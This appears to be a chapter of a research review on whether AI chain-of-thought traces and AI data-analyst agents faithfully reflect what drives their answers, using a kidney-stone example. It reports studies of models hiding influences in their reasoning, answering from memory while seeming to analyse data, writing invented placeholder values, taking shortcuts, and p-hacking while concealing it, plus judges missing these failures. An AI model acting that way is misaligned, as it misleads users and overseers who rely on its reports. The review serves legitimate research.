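Scientists often give models cues of this kind, usually without meaning to. Suppose a surgeon uploads the kidney-stone table and writes, "We expect the new procedure to do better. Which treatment is more successful?" The remark resembles the professor's opinion in the hint test, though it doesn't instruct the model to favour B. An agent that can see its own verdict from an earlier session has a cue similar to the other social cue, the supposed earlier answer. By Young's first method, models acknowledged these two cues least often. The test used multiple-choice questions, so the exact rates may not carry over to data analysis.

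The influence is probably harder to see when the model can choose its method. In a hint test, the model has to argue for an answer that is usually wrong, and a knowledgeable reader may notice the flaw. With the kidney-stone table, the surgeon's expectation can change the answer just by leading the model to pool the patients, which involves no arithmetic error. The model can then write that pooling uses all the available data, which is true, and leave out that it would have split the patients if the surgeon had said nothing.

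Some expectations should influence the analysis. If the surgeon writes that patients with large stones usually had open surgery, a good analyst would use this information about how the data arose and say so. The expectation that B will do better contains no such information. The model may mention that expectation in its trace and add that it will assess the data independently, but it could just as easily write this whether or not the expectation had an effect.

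The surgeon can test whether the remark affected the verdict by running the analysis several times with it and several times without it. One run of each is not enough because verdicts also vary by chance. Suppose B wins in 14 of 20 runs with the remark and in 5 of 20 without it. The remark then probably accounts for about nine of the 14 verdicts for B, even if all 14 traces give the same reasonable argument for pooling and none shows which verdicts the remark changed.

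## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A researcher who can edit a model's written reasoning can test whether the answer depends on it. Suppose a model writes that open surgery succeeded for 73% of large stones. The researcher can change that figure to 53%, leave the data unchanged and have the model continue from there. If the answer changes, it depended on that step. If it stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the error.

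### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed four such edits and tried them on a 2023 chat model with 175 billion parameters. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning before answering each multiple-choice question.

| Edit | Procedure | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the chain after each sentence and ask for the answer | Had the model settled on its answer before the reasoning ended? |
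| Inserted mistake | Make one sentence wrong and let the model write the rest | Does the model build on what it has written? |
| Filler | Replace the whole chain with dots | Does extra computation explain the benefit, whatever the words are? |
| Paraphrase | Have a model that has not seen the question reword the start, then let the original model write the rest | Does the exact wording carry hidden information? |

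How often the chain of thought changed the answer varied widely by task, from less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions to more than 60% on algebra word problems. Inserting mistakes into the chain produced almost the same ranking of tasks. Steps could also change answers without making them much more accurate. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the steps raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet answers depended on them more than in any other task except algebra.

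On seven of the eight sets of questions, the chain of thought changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the large model's. On addition problems, it changed fewer answers as the models got bigger or the sums got easier, probably because a model depends less on written steps when it can already answer directly.

Filler dots did not raise accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so for this model the benefit seems to have come from the content of the steps. The filler result may not hold everywhere, since Wang cites later work in which meaningless tokens kept much of the benefit on some tasks. A model may also do worse with dots because it has rarely seen text like that.

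None of these edits can prove that reasoning is faithful. If an edit changes the answer, the text mattered, but it may still leave out something else that mattered. When the answer survives truncation, the model did not need the sentences that were cut, though they could still accurately describe how it reached the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the model's real reasoning independently to compare it with the text. Three years later, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) still describes the available measures as proxies, because there is no gold standard.

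### Inserted mistakes on easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined how difficulty affects the way a model responds to a mistake in its written steps. They took a model's correct multi-step answers, changed one step in each, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In one word problem, "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" became 7 more apples and a total of 12. The model could then write 8 without mentioning the mistake, point out that the problem says 3, or continue with 12. On exam questions, the inserted mistake was a sentence, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

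The table shows how often the model ended with a wrong answer after the edit.

| Model | School word problems (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, mistakes did more damage on the harder sets. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the mistakes were wrong numbers in the word problems and wrong sentences in the other two sets, so Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations on Gemma. Wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on school problems and 64.5% on long arithmetic expressions. For wrong sentences, the figures were 6.5% and 18.6%. Both kinds of mistake did more damage on the long arithmetic, where wrong numbers were much more harmful than wrong sentences.

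They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty. I would not rely on that figure, because they treat long arithmetic as the hardest task, yet wrong sentences did less damage there than on the exam questions. Comparing subjects within the exam gives better evidence, because the format and the kinds of mistake stayed the same. Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, one of its best subjects, to 53.7% in global facts, one of its worst.

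The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Two people who read a random sample of Gemma's continuations found that the mistake had led to a wrong answer in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for exam questions and none for school problems.

Jia and Mu call the chain decorative when the model reaches the right answer despite the mistake, but this goes too far because the model writes new steps after the edit, and its answer may depend on those. If the mistake is "5 + 3 = 7", a model that ignores the 7 and adds 5 and 3 again is still doing the sum in writing. It is also hard to tell whether a model ignored the mistake or corrected it. An automatic judge classified between 4% and 89% of the continuations that ended correctly as ignoring the mistake, depending on the judge's instructions.

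The third model in the table had learned to write long reasoning, and mistakes seldom misled it. Jia and Mu suggest that its training made it better at checking itself. But they edited the steps it wrote after its long chain of thought, when it had probably already found an answer, so the edit may have come too late to affect that answer much. All three models are also small by current standards.

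Mistakes were more likely to lead to a wrong answer when they came early. Across Gemma's tasks, 33.5% of mistakes a quarter of the way through did so, compared with 22.5% at three quarters. In an analysis, the early steps usually include reading the data and choosing the method.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reports a similar contrast for an agent built on GPT-4o. Reversing the agent's first step left the answer essentially unchanged in 96% of science cases but only 20% of mathematics cases. This is weak evidence because the study gives its sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 traces in another, and 30 traces are too few to produce the percentages it lists.

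### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Truncation can also show when a model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used truncation and two other methods to study two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in a chain, they tried to predict which of four options the model would finally choose.

The researchers used three methods. In the first, they interrupted the model and made it answer. In the second, they gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the reasoning had reached an answer. In the third, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, to predict the final choice from chains cut at random points. A simpler probe that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance. The successful version combined the states of different tokens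 and learned which ones to give more weight.

On exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while Gemini could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, so the models apparently had to work out those answers as they wrote. The difference between the two sets of questions was much larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

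On an exam question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probability hardly changed. The probability stayed at 90% or above throughout 215 of 522 exam chains. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because it reads like deliberation although the answer is already settled.

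Wang treats probe results like these as evidence only of timing unless an intervention supports them. The forced answers provide some of that support, since the model itself could often give its final answer when interrupted. Even so, an answer that looks settled can still change. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer at the 38th step to account for the version number. Stopping the model whenever the probe reached 95% would have saved 68% of the tokens on exam questions and kept 97% of its accuracy, so the remaining text contributed little on average but corrected some answers.

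Expressions of doubt are only a rough guide to what is happening inside the model. Backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations made up 4.5% of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's less certain exam chains and 2.0% in chains where certainty stayed above 90%. They were more common when the model was unsure, but they also appeared when the answer never changed. They did not consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

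### Steps that look important and steps that matter

A reader usually judges a step's importance from its wording. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared such judgments with a measurement. For each step $t$, they had the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and recorded how often it reached the original final answer. The importance of the step is the difference

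$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{prompt, steps } 1, \ldots, t) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{prompt, steps } 1, \ldots, t-1)$$

They call a step consequential if it changes this probability by more than 10 percentage points and chance is an unlikely explanation.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look like ordinary self-checks. The first, that it might have made an error in the problem setup, made no difference to the probability. The second, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, led it to a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

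Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote on mathematics problems with thinking off and a smaller share with it on. Hard competition problems almost always had at least one consequential step, but school problems did less often. This agrees with the other evidence that steps matter more on harder questions.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to find these steps from the text alone. Without special training, even the best judge performed far below the limit set by measurement noise. Training helped, mainly on chains with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges considered most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in chains with wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% were in chains with correct answers. Picking at random would have been right about 2% of the time. Wrong chains may be easier partly because the consequential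 step is often the one that states the final answer. All the judges were Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters, so a stronger model or a human expert might do better.

A step with no measured importance can still be necessary. To compare treatments for large stones, a model has to divide 192 by 263. If it does this correctly in every continuation, the step that contains the division scores zero, because the model would have done the division anyway. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with an example from logic, but they seem to overlook it when they interpret another result. With thinking on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%, and they conclude that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began writing. However, they measured that likelihood by letting the model write all its reasoning, so a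 high value doesn't show that the model could answer without writing the steps.

### How a necessary chain can omit an influence

Some of these results seem to conflict with the hint tests, in which models often failed to acknowledge the hints that had changed their answers. Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler test to chains that had failed the hint test. If replacing such a chain with dots changes the answer, the chain counts as faithful under the filler test despite having failed the hint test.

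Both results can be correct because the tests measure different things. The hint test measures whether the written steps report what influenced the model, while editing the steps tests whether they influenced the answer. Suppose the surgeon's remark leads a model to pool the patients, and the model then writes out its calculation of both success rates. Changing one of the rates could reverse the model's verdict, so the verdict depends on the calculation, but the calculation doesn't show why the model pooled the patients.

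A harder task makes an influence on the model more likely to show up in the written steps only when the influence itself is complicated. Wang notes that chains of thought are most useful for detecting harmful behaviour when the behaviour requires step-by-step computation. A model that cannot do something without writing it down has to leave some record of it. But a model can understand a remark like "we expect the new procedure to do better" without working through it in writing, so the remark can affect the choice of method without appearing in the text.

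A strong cue can also leave little for the reasoning to change. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. A cue that favoured the author raised the share of answers in the author's favour from 37% to 95%, while the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. When nearly every continuation reaches the same answer, no single step can raise that answer's probability much, even if the model uses the written steps to reach it.

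Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compared several ways to detect chains that conceal a hint. Truncation was right 54% of the time with one model and 52% with another. Chance was 50% because both kinds of chain counted equally. Their own method, which tracks a model's internal states across its layers and over the course of the reasoning, reached 85% and 88%. However, ten other models had written the chains, and the researchers read the internal states of two small models as they processed the text. The method may therefore help identify suspicious text, but neither its scores nor truncation's can show what happened inside the models that wrote it.

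### Easy and hard parts of the kidney-stone analysis

A single analysis can contain both kinds of reasoning. A model can easily say that 93% is higher than 87%, and it may have memorized the answer. It is harder to apply the same mix of patients to both treatments, which gives about 83% for A and 78% for B when 51% of patients have small stones and 49% have large ones.

An experimenter could test whether the calculation and verdict depend on the written steps by changing A's success rate for large stones from 73% to 53% in the reasoning, just before the model calculates the adjusted rates. A's adjusted rate would then be $0.51 \times 93\% + 0.49 \times 53\% \approx 73\%$, which is lower than B's. If the model reports 73% and recommends B, both the calculation and the verdict depended on the written figure. If it reports 73% but still recommends A, the calculation used the figure but the verdict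 came from another source, perhaps memory. If it goes back to the table and gets 83%, it has corrected the mistake, but the test has not shown whether the verdict needed the calculation. Changing the table itself would instead test whether the conclusion follows the data.

The choice of method is harder to assess because the model may state it in only one sentence. Someone could replace "compare patients within each stone size" with "pool the patients, because a larger sample is more reliable". If the model then pools them and recommends B, that sentence can determine the recommendation, but the test would not show why the model originally chose to compare within stone sizes.

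When a model works through a long calculation in prose, the result probably depends on the written figures, so they are worth checking closely, especially the early ones. A good argument for a familiar verdict or a choice of method is worth checking too, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model reached that verdict or choice. This limitation matters more with an agent, which can do the long calculation in code and use prose mainly to choose the method and interpret the result.

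## Whether an AI analyst's conclusion follows the data

An agent can load a data set, run sensible code and still give the answer it would have given without the data. Editing its written steps may not reveal this, but changing the data and asking the same question again can. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran this test with 18 biology questions.

### Three versions of each data set

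The questions come from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in individual cells. Zhang and Li needed questions they could settle with a simple statistic computed from the supplied data. They found only 22 and dropped four because the data did not support the official answer.

One question is which gene identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon: PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7. The statistic for each gene is its average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. PECAM1, the official answer, has the highest value. The researchers then made three new versions of the data.

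| Version | Change to the tendon data | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence intact | Shuffle the cells and genes, rename cells and donors | Keep PECAM1 |
| Evidence withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | Change the answer or say that the data cannot decide |
| Evidence reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | Answer PAX7 |

The researchers recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each change had worked. They also rewrote all the files, including the originals, in the same format, because one agent in an early trial had discovered a swap from a file name left in a header.

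Each run started in a fresh workspace without web access. The agent gave an answer, stated its confidence level, and said whether the data supported the answer. Three Claude models and two GPT models ran every version three times. Biomni, a biomedical agent built on one of the Claude models, ran each version once.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Let $E$ be the original data, $E_w$ the version with the evidence withdrawn and $E_r$ the version with it reversed. If $a$ is the agent's answer, $c^*$ the official answer and $c'$ the answer that the reversed data support, then

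$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\big[\,a(E) = c^* \;\text{and}\; \big(a(E_w) \neq a(E) \;\text{or}\; \text{flag}(E_w)\big) \;\text{and}\; a(E_r) = c'\,\big]$$

$\text{flag}(E_w)$ means the agent states that the data do not support an answer. Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of runs that are correct on the original data and whose matching runs respond to both changes. The middle condition is lenient because an agent that raises this flag passes even if it still picks the official answer.

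The measure needs several runs because one run cannot show whether an answer is grounded in the data. Suppose two agents recommend A from the kidney-stone table, and their traces are identical. After someone swaps the column headings, one agent switches to B and the other still recommends A, a difference that could not have been predicted from the original traces.

Zhang and Li prove more generally that, for any single run, one can construct two agents that produce the same trace and answer but respond differently when the data change. A score computed only from that run would be the same for both agents. A trace from one run therefore can't show with certainty whether an agent's conclusion follows the data, but it can still be useful evidence. For example, an agent is probably answering from memory if it writes that it is.

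### What happened when the evidence changed

When the evidence was intact, the Claude agents gave the same answer after shuffling and renaming 98% of the time, exactly as often as when they repeated a run on the original data.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
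| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Claude Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% with only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. When the data was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%. With the evidence withdrawn, they still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit.

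On the tendon question, all 16 runs chose PECAM1 from the original data. Three, all by Haiku, responded to both the deletion of PECAM1 and the swap. Two kept PECAM1 after the deletion but switched to PAX7 after the swap, which suggests they had ruled out the other options. The remaining eleven chose PECAM1 every time, as one would expect if they were recalling the answer.

Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't say that evidence was missing. Under a stricter measure that requires agents to say this, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. The ranking is also uncertain because there were only 18 questions. For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversed data runs from 39% to 80%.

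### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore reversed data because it analyses them badly or because it relies on the textbook answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name in the data and the text with a meaningless code. The codes left the evidence unchanged but made the questions much harder to answer from memory.

For the Claude agents, accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy with data barely changed (94% and 91%), so the agents could do the analysis. The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The GPT models' results changed similarly.

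This is good evidence that prior knowledge competes with the data. But knowing the biology also gives an agent a reason to distrust data that contradict it, and hiding the names removes that reason. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents were clinging to a recalled answer or justifiably doubting the data. The effect also doesn't appear in a comparison across the original 18 questions, where agents followed reversed data in 62% of runs where they had answered correctly without data and 57% of the others. That comparison is weak, however, because agents could answer nearly all the questions without data.

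### Noticing without acting

Many agents noticed the missing evidence and gave the official answer anyway, which Zhang and Li call "noticing without acting". After the evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, yet they gave the official answer in 84% of those runs. Their average confidence fell only from 90 to 69 out of 100.

The multiple-choice format accounts for much of this. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene TMPRSS2 from the data. Sonnet 5 reported that the gene was absent and called its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation", but still had to choose an option. When the researchers added the option that the data were insufficient, Sonnet chose it. The Claude agents chose this option 57% of the time across all withdrawal runs and never on the original data. Their credit for the official answer in the withdrawal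 runs fell from 77% to 31%.

Even without that option, sticking to the official answer can be a reasonable inference. If one of four genes is missing from the data and the data rule out the other three, the missing gene is the best choice. The agent has used the supplied data here, but the run fails the withdrawal condition unless the agent also notes that the gene is missing.

Zhang and Li then asked whether other models would catch these failures. The main judge, Claude Opus 5.5, received the question, the official answer and a condensed trace, with each message or tool output limited to 1,200 characters and the middle of very long traces removed. It did not know that anyone had changed the data. Counting ties as half, it scored a run that followed the reversed data above one that did not follow it only 12% of the time. The figure was 11% under the benchmark's own scoring, and a GPT judge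 did no better than Claude.

Condensing the traces was probably not the main problem. When the researchers told the Opus judge that the agent's own analysis had to support its conclusion, and that matching the official answer was not enough, the figure rose to 83% on the same condensed traces. For example, three agents noticed that a data set contained no cells from deep tooth decay but still named a gene as more active there. The judge gave each of them 7 out of 10 under the standard instructions and 3 under the new ones. Zhang and Li did not check the judges' scores against human ratings.

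### Reasonable doubts about the data

A scientist should sometimes reject what the data show. In one test, the researchers altered the data so that RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, appeared to be active in cone cells instead. Sonnet 5 found that the gene's average activity was about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, concluded that the gene was probably mislabelled, and answered "rods" from known biology. It was right to suspect the RHO column, since the researchers had changed it.

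The wording of the tendon question causes a similar difficulty. It asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells, and swapping two columns doesn't change what the original scientists used. An agent that answers PECAM1 is arguably correct.

But such doubt explains only part of the result. Most runs that kept the official answer never mentioned a conflict with known biology. Agents also followed only 67% of reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in how common a cell type was. Two of the 18 questions allow a second defensible analysis, but excluding them raised the share of reversals that agents followed from 61% to only 65%.

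The best response to a suspicious data set is to report both what it shows and what it conflicts with. With the kidney-stone headings swapped, an agent could say that the table favours B, that published figures favour A, and that someone should check the labels. A single multiple-choice answer can't express this. It is worrying when an agent gives the textbook conclusion without telling the reader that the table supports the opposite one.

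An analysis can follow the data and still be inaccurate. Zhang and Li also tested agents on four synthetic genetics problems, for which the agents had little to recall. One problem asked how much a DNA loop's strength differed between patients and controls. Opus 5.5 answered 1.87, then −1.87 after the researchers swapped the two groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so its answer reversed with the data but was wrong both times.

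### How agents handle evidence during a run

Comparing answers shows whether an agent responded to the data, but not what it did with each intermediate result. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined this in eight areas, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They ran agents more than 25,000 times, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds (the software that prompts a model and runs its tools).

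For a sample of these runs, they labelled the steps in the trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and recorded which steps referred to which. They then looked for good and bad patterns.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathers evidence and does not use it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
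| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all labelled traces, including those in which nothing refuted the agent's belief, as can happen when its first hypothesis is correct. It does not mean that agents ignored three quarters of refutations.

The figure for unused evidence is also hard to interpret because it combines details an agent may have little reason to discuss, such as a message that a file was saved, with serious mistakes, such as ignoring a chemical test that contradicts the agent's hypothesis. The figure was highest, at 82%, in routine workflows such as building a simulation, where agents performed best, and lowest, at 60%, in areas that required testing hypotheses.

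Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces, although it was also one of the models under study. It labelled only traces from the scaffold in which the agent writes its reasoning alongside its actions. On 25 traces, its labels agreed with people's 95.7% of the time, slightly more than people agreed with each other (92.6%). This is evidence that the labels describe the text accurately, but not that they show what influenced the answer.

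They also estimated what determines success. Their abstract attributes 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model, but in their analysis this figure belongs to reasoning ability, which they estimated from 20 to 25 test questions in each area. The task environment and its breadth accounted for another 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The base model and reasoning ability are related because reasoning ability differs between models, but with only three models, its effect is difficult to separate from the effects of their other differences.

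In a further experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the start of an earlier successful run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results, and let them continue. On a routine machine-learning task, one or two successful steps were enough to raise the success rate. When identifying molecules or ions, or planning chemical syntheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, leaving only the last step or two to complete.

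In the experiment, a good beginning did not enable the agents to finish the harder tasks. This does not establish the researchers' broader conclusion that better scaffolds cannot repair the agents' reasoning. The main results are success rates, which do not measure whether agents handled evidence better after seeing a good example. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

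Newer models can still have similar success rates and very different traces. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) gave 124 scientific tasks to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and a model judged that they succeeded between 84% and 89% of the time. Claude averaged 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08, counting failures such as a tool call that returned an error. These counts are weak evidence of whether the conclusions followed from the results, because an agent can recover from a failed call and may misinterpret a result without triggering an error message.

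### Correct answers reached by shortcuts

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied a related problem in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call it "solution hacking" when a model gets the right answer through guessing, searching or recall instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. They collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to competition and frontier-level problems, and had a panel of models judge each one.

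The panel found shortcuts in 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of the answers marked correct. Among all solutions, the share with shortcuts rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on the hardest set. Some hard problems also have answers that are easy to guess and check, so difficulty is not the only cause.

In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate, checked that the metal makes up 81% of its mass, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out. An AI analyst would do much the same if it recalled that stone size confounds the comparison of kidney-stone treatments, saw that splitting the data by size reverses the result, and never considered another variable, such as the surgeon's experience.

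In another problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the check proves the answer, which is enough for someone who only needs the factors. A shortcut by their definition can therefore produce a well-supported result even if it is poor evidence of a skill.

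The judgments are uncertain too. Experts labelled 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with them about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, but with these error rates the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions truly contained one. A separate correction, which adjusted an earlier judge's results to match the expert labels, supports their claim better. It raised the estimates for three strong models in every subject, for instance from 31% to about 37% in mathematics.

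They also told the same three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, but the instructions also kept the models from solving some problems they could have solved without shortcuts.

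### Analysing a whole study

An agent is less likely to succeed from memory when it has to produce large tables of results from raw data. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 published studies in computational biology. The agent received the raw data, a research objective and instructions on the methods, and had up to 24 hours to produce outputs such as counts of gene activity or lists of genes that differed between conditions. It could not access the original paper or its processed results.

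A program compared the 138 requested outputs with the published ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models, with an average of 48% of the outputs per study matching closely enough to pass. Kimi K3 scored 47%, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 46%. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

The pass mark may make these scores too low. The program multiplies several measures of agreement, so an output with 0.92 on each of three measures scores 0.78 and misses the 0.80 mark. The researchers chose 0.80 because, in a sample of 25 outputs from one model, it was the average score of those that experts considered mostly accurate or better. Unless those outputs all scored nearly the same, some acceptable ones must have fallen below the mark. Formatting also affected the scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, partly because it changed required column names and broke other format rules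 in three studies. Leaving those studies out for every model moved it from seventh place to second.

Agents averaged 10% on studies with more than 100 GB of raw data and 36% on studies with less. They passed 30% of outputs made directly from the raw data, 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those three or more steps away. Accumulating errors could explain the drop at three or more steps, but not why agents did better on outputs two steps away than on those made directly from the raw data.

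The lowest-scoring attempts more often contained placeholder output, where the agent wrote dummy, empty or invented values instead of deriving them from the data. A model identified these cases from the traces and outputs. Placeholder output is more serious than a failed run because a table of invented values can look complete to someone who sees only the final files.

All the researchers worked for Edison Scientific, and several had helped develop Kosmos, a research agent. Their benchmark measures how well agents carry out a plan. The instructions specify the tools, parameters and comparisons for each output, because another valid method could produce different numbers and fail the test. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent would have chosen a suitable method itself.

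## How AI analysts choose methods and state verdicts

When researchers ask an agent a question, they seldom specify the method as fully as Koch and colleagues did, so the agent has to choose part of it.

### One question, many specifications

Suppose a surgeon asks only whether open surgery works better than the newer operation. The agent has to decide whether a small remaining stone fragment counts as success, what to do about patients who missed the three-month check, whether to adjust for surgeon experience as well as stone size, whether to compare rates or odds, and how to calculate the standard error. With two reasonable options each, these five choices give $2^5 = 32$ specifications, and ten choices would give 1,024.

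An agent can justify all five choices, calculate everything correctly and report its reasons faithfully, but if its reasoning covers only one specification, the reader still won't know what the other 31 would have shown. This is true even when the reasoning discloses every hint and other influence.

The gap matters more if the agent tried several specifications and reported the most favourable one, a practice known as p-hacking. When there is no real effect, a single valid test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. For ten independent tests, the chance that at least one does so is

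$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Tests on the same data are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. If the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 29%. It falls to about 13% at a correlation of 0.9, and to 5% if the tests are effectively identical. The expected number of false positives is 0.5 in every case, so when correlations are high, false positives tend to occur together. Ten significant results from similar specifications may therefore be only slightly better evidence than one.

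An analyst who runs a single test can have the same problem if different data would have led to a different test. Gelman and Loken (2013) called this the "garden of forking paths".

Researchers have measured the range of defensible answers by giving many teams the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, and 20 found significant evidence that they do. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. Studies like these take months or years to organize, but AI agents can now repeat them quickly.

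### Thousands of runs on three data sets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets: the referee data, a trial of AI tools for programmers, and a long series of American election surveys. They fixed the quantity each agent had to estimate, so that disagreements would come from the method, not from different readings of the question. The agents chose their own variables, sample, model and standard errors. All four underlying models date from 2025.

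They also tested five versions of the prompt. The first was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as probably false, and the third described it as probably true. In the fourth, they asked the agent to search exhaustively for the specification that most supported the hypothesis. In the fifth, they also told the agent to achieve this by any means and not to mention it in the report.

On the election data, even runs that passed a review of their methods differed on the direction of the effect. Runs supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often with the fifth prompt than with the sceptical one, depending on the data set. Merely expecting the hypothesis to be true or false made a modest difference. Results also differed between models given the same prompt, especially on the referee and programming data.

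Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the full trace of every run, and 67% passed. The table shows how many failed.

| Prompt | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder 480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis probably false | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Hypothesis probably true | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Search for support | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Search for support, strongest wording | 57% | 48% | 84% |

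The review removed many of the runs that had searched for support, but 43% of those with the most strongly worded prompt still passed. Excluding the runs that failed review reduced the prompt's effect but did not eliminate it. The reviewer was also one of the models under review, and Bertran and colleagues call the evaluation of such reviewers an open question. The overall pass rate is not settled either, because *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) quotes 86% from the journal version published in July 2026.

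In another test, the agents received one human team's written specification from the referee study and could deviate from it where they saw a reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's, so the choices the team had left unstated made little difference, at least for that specification.

### What the agents disagree about

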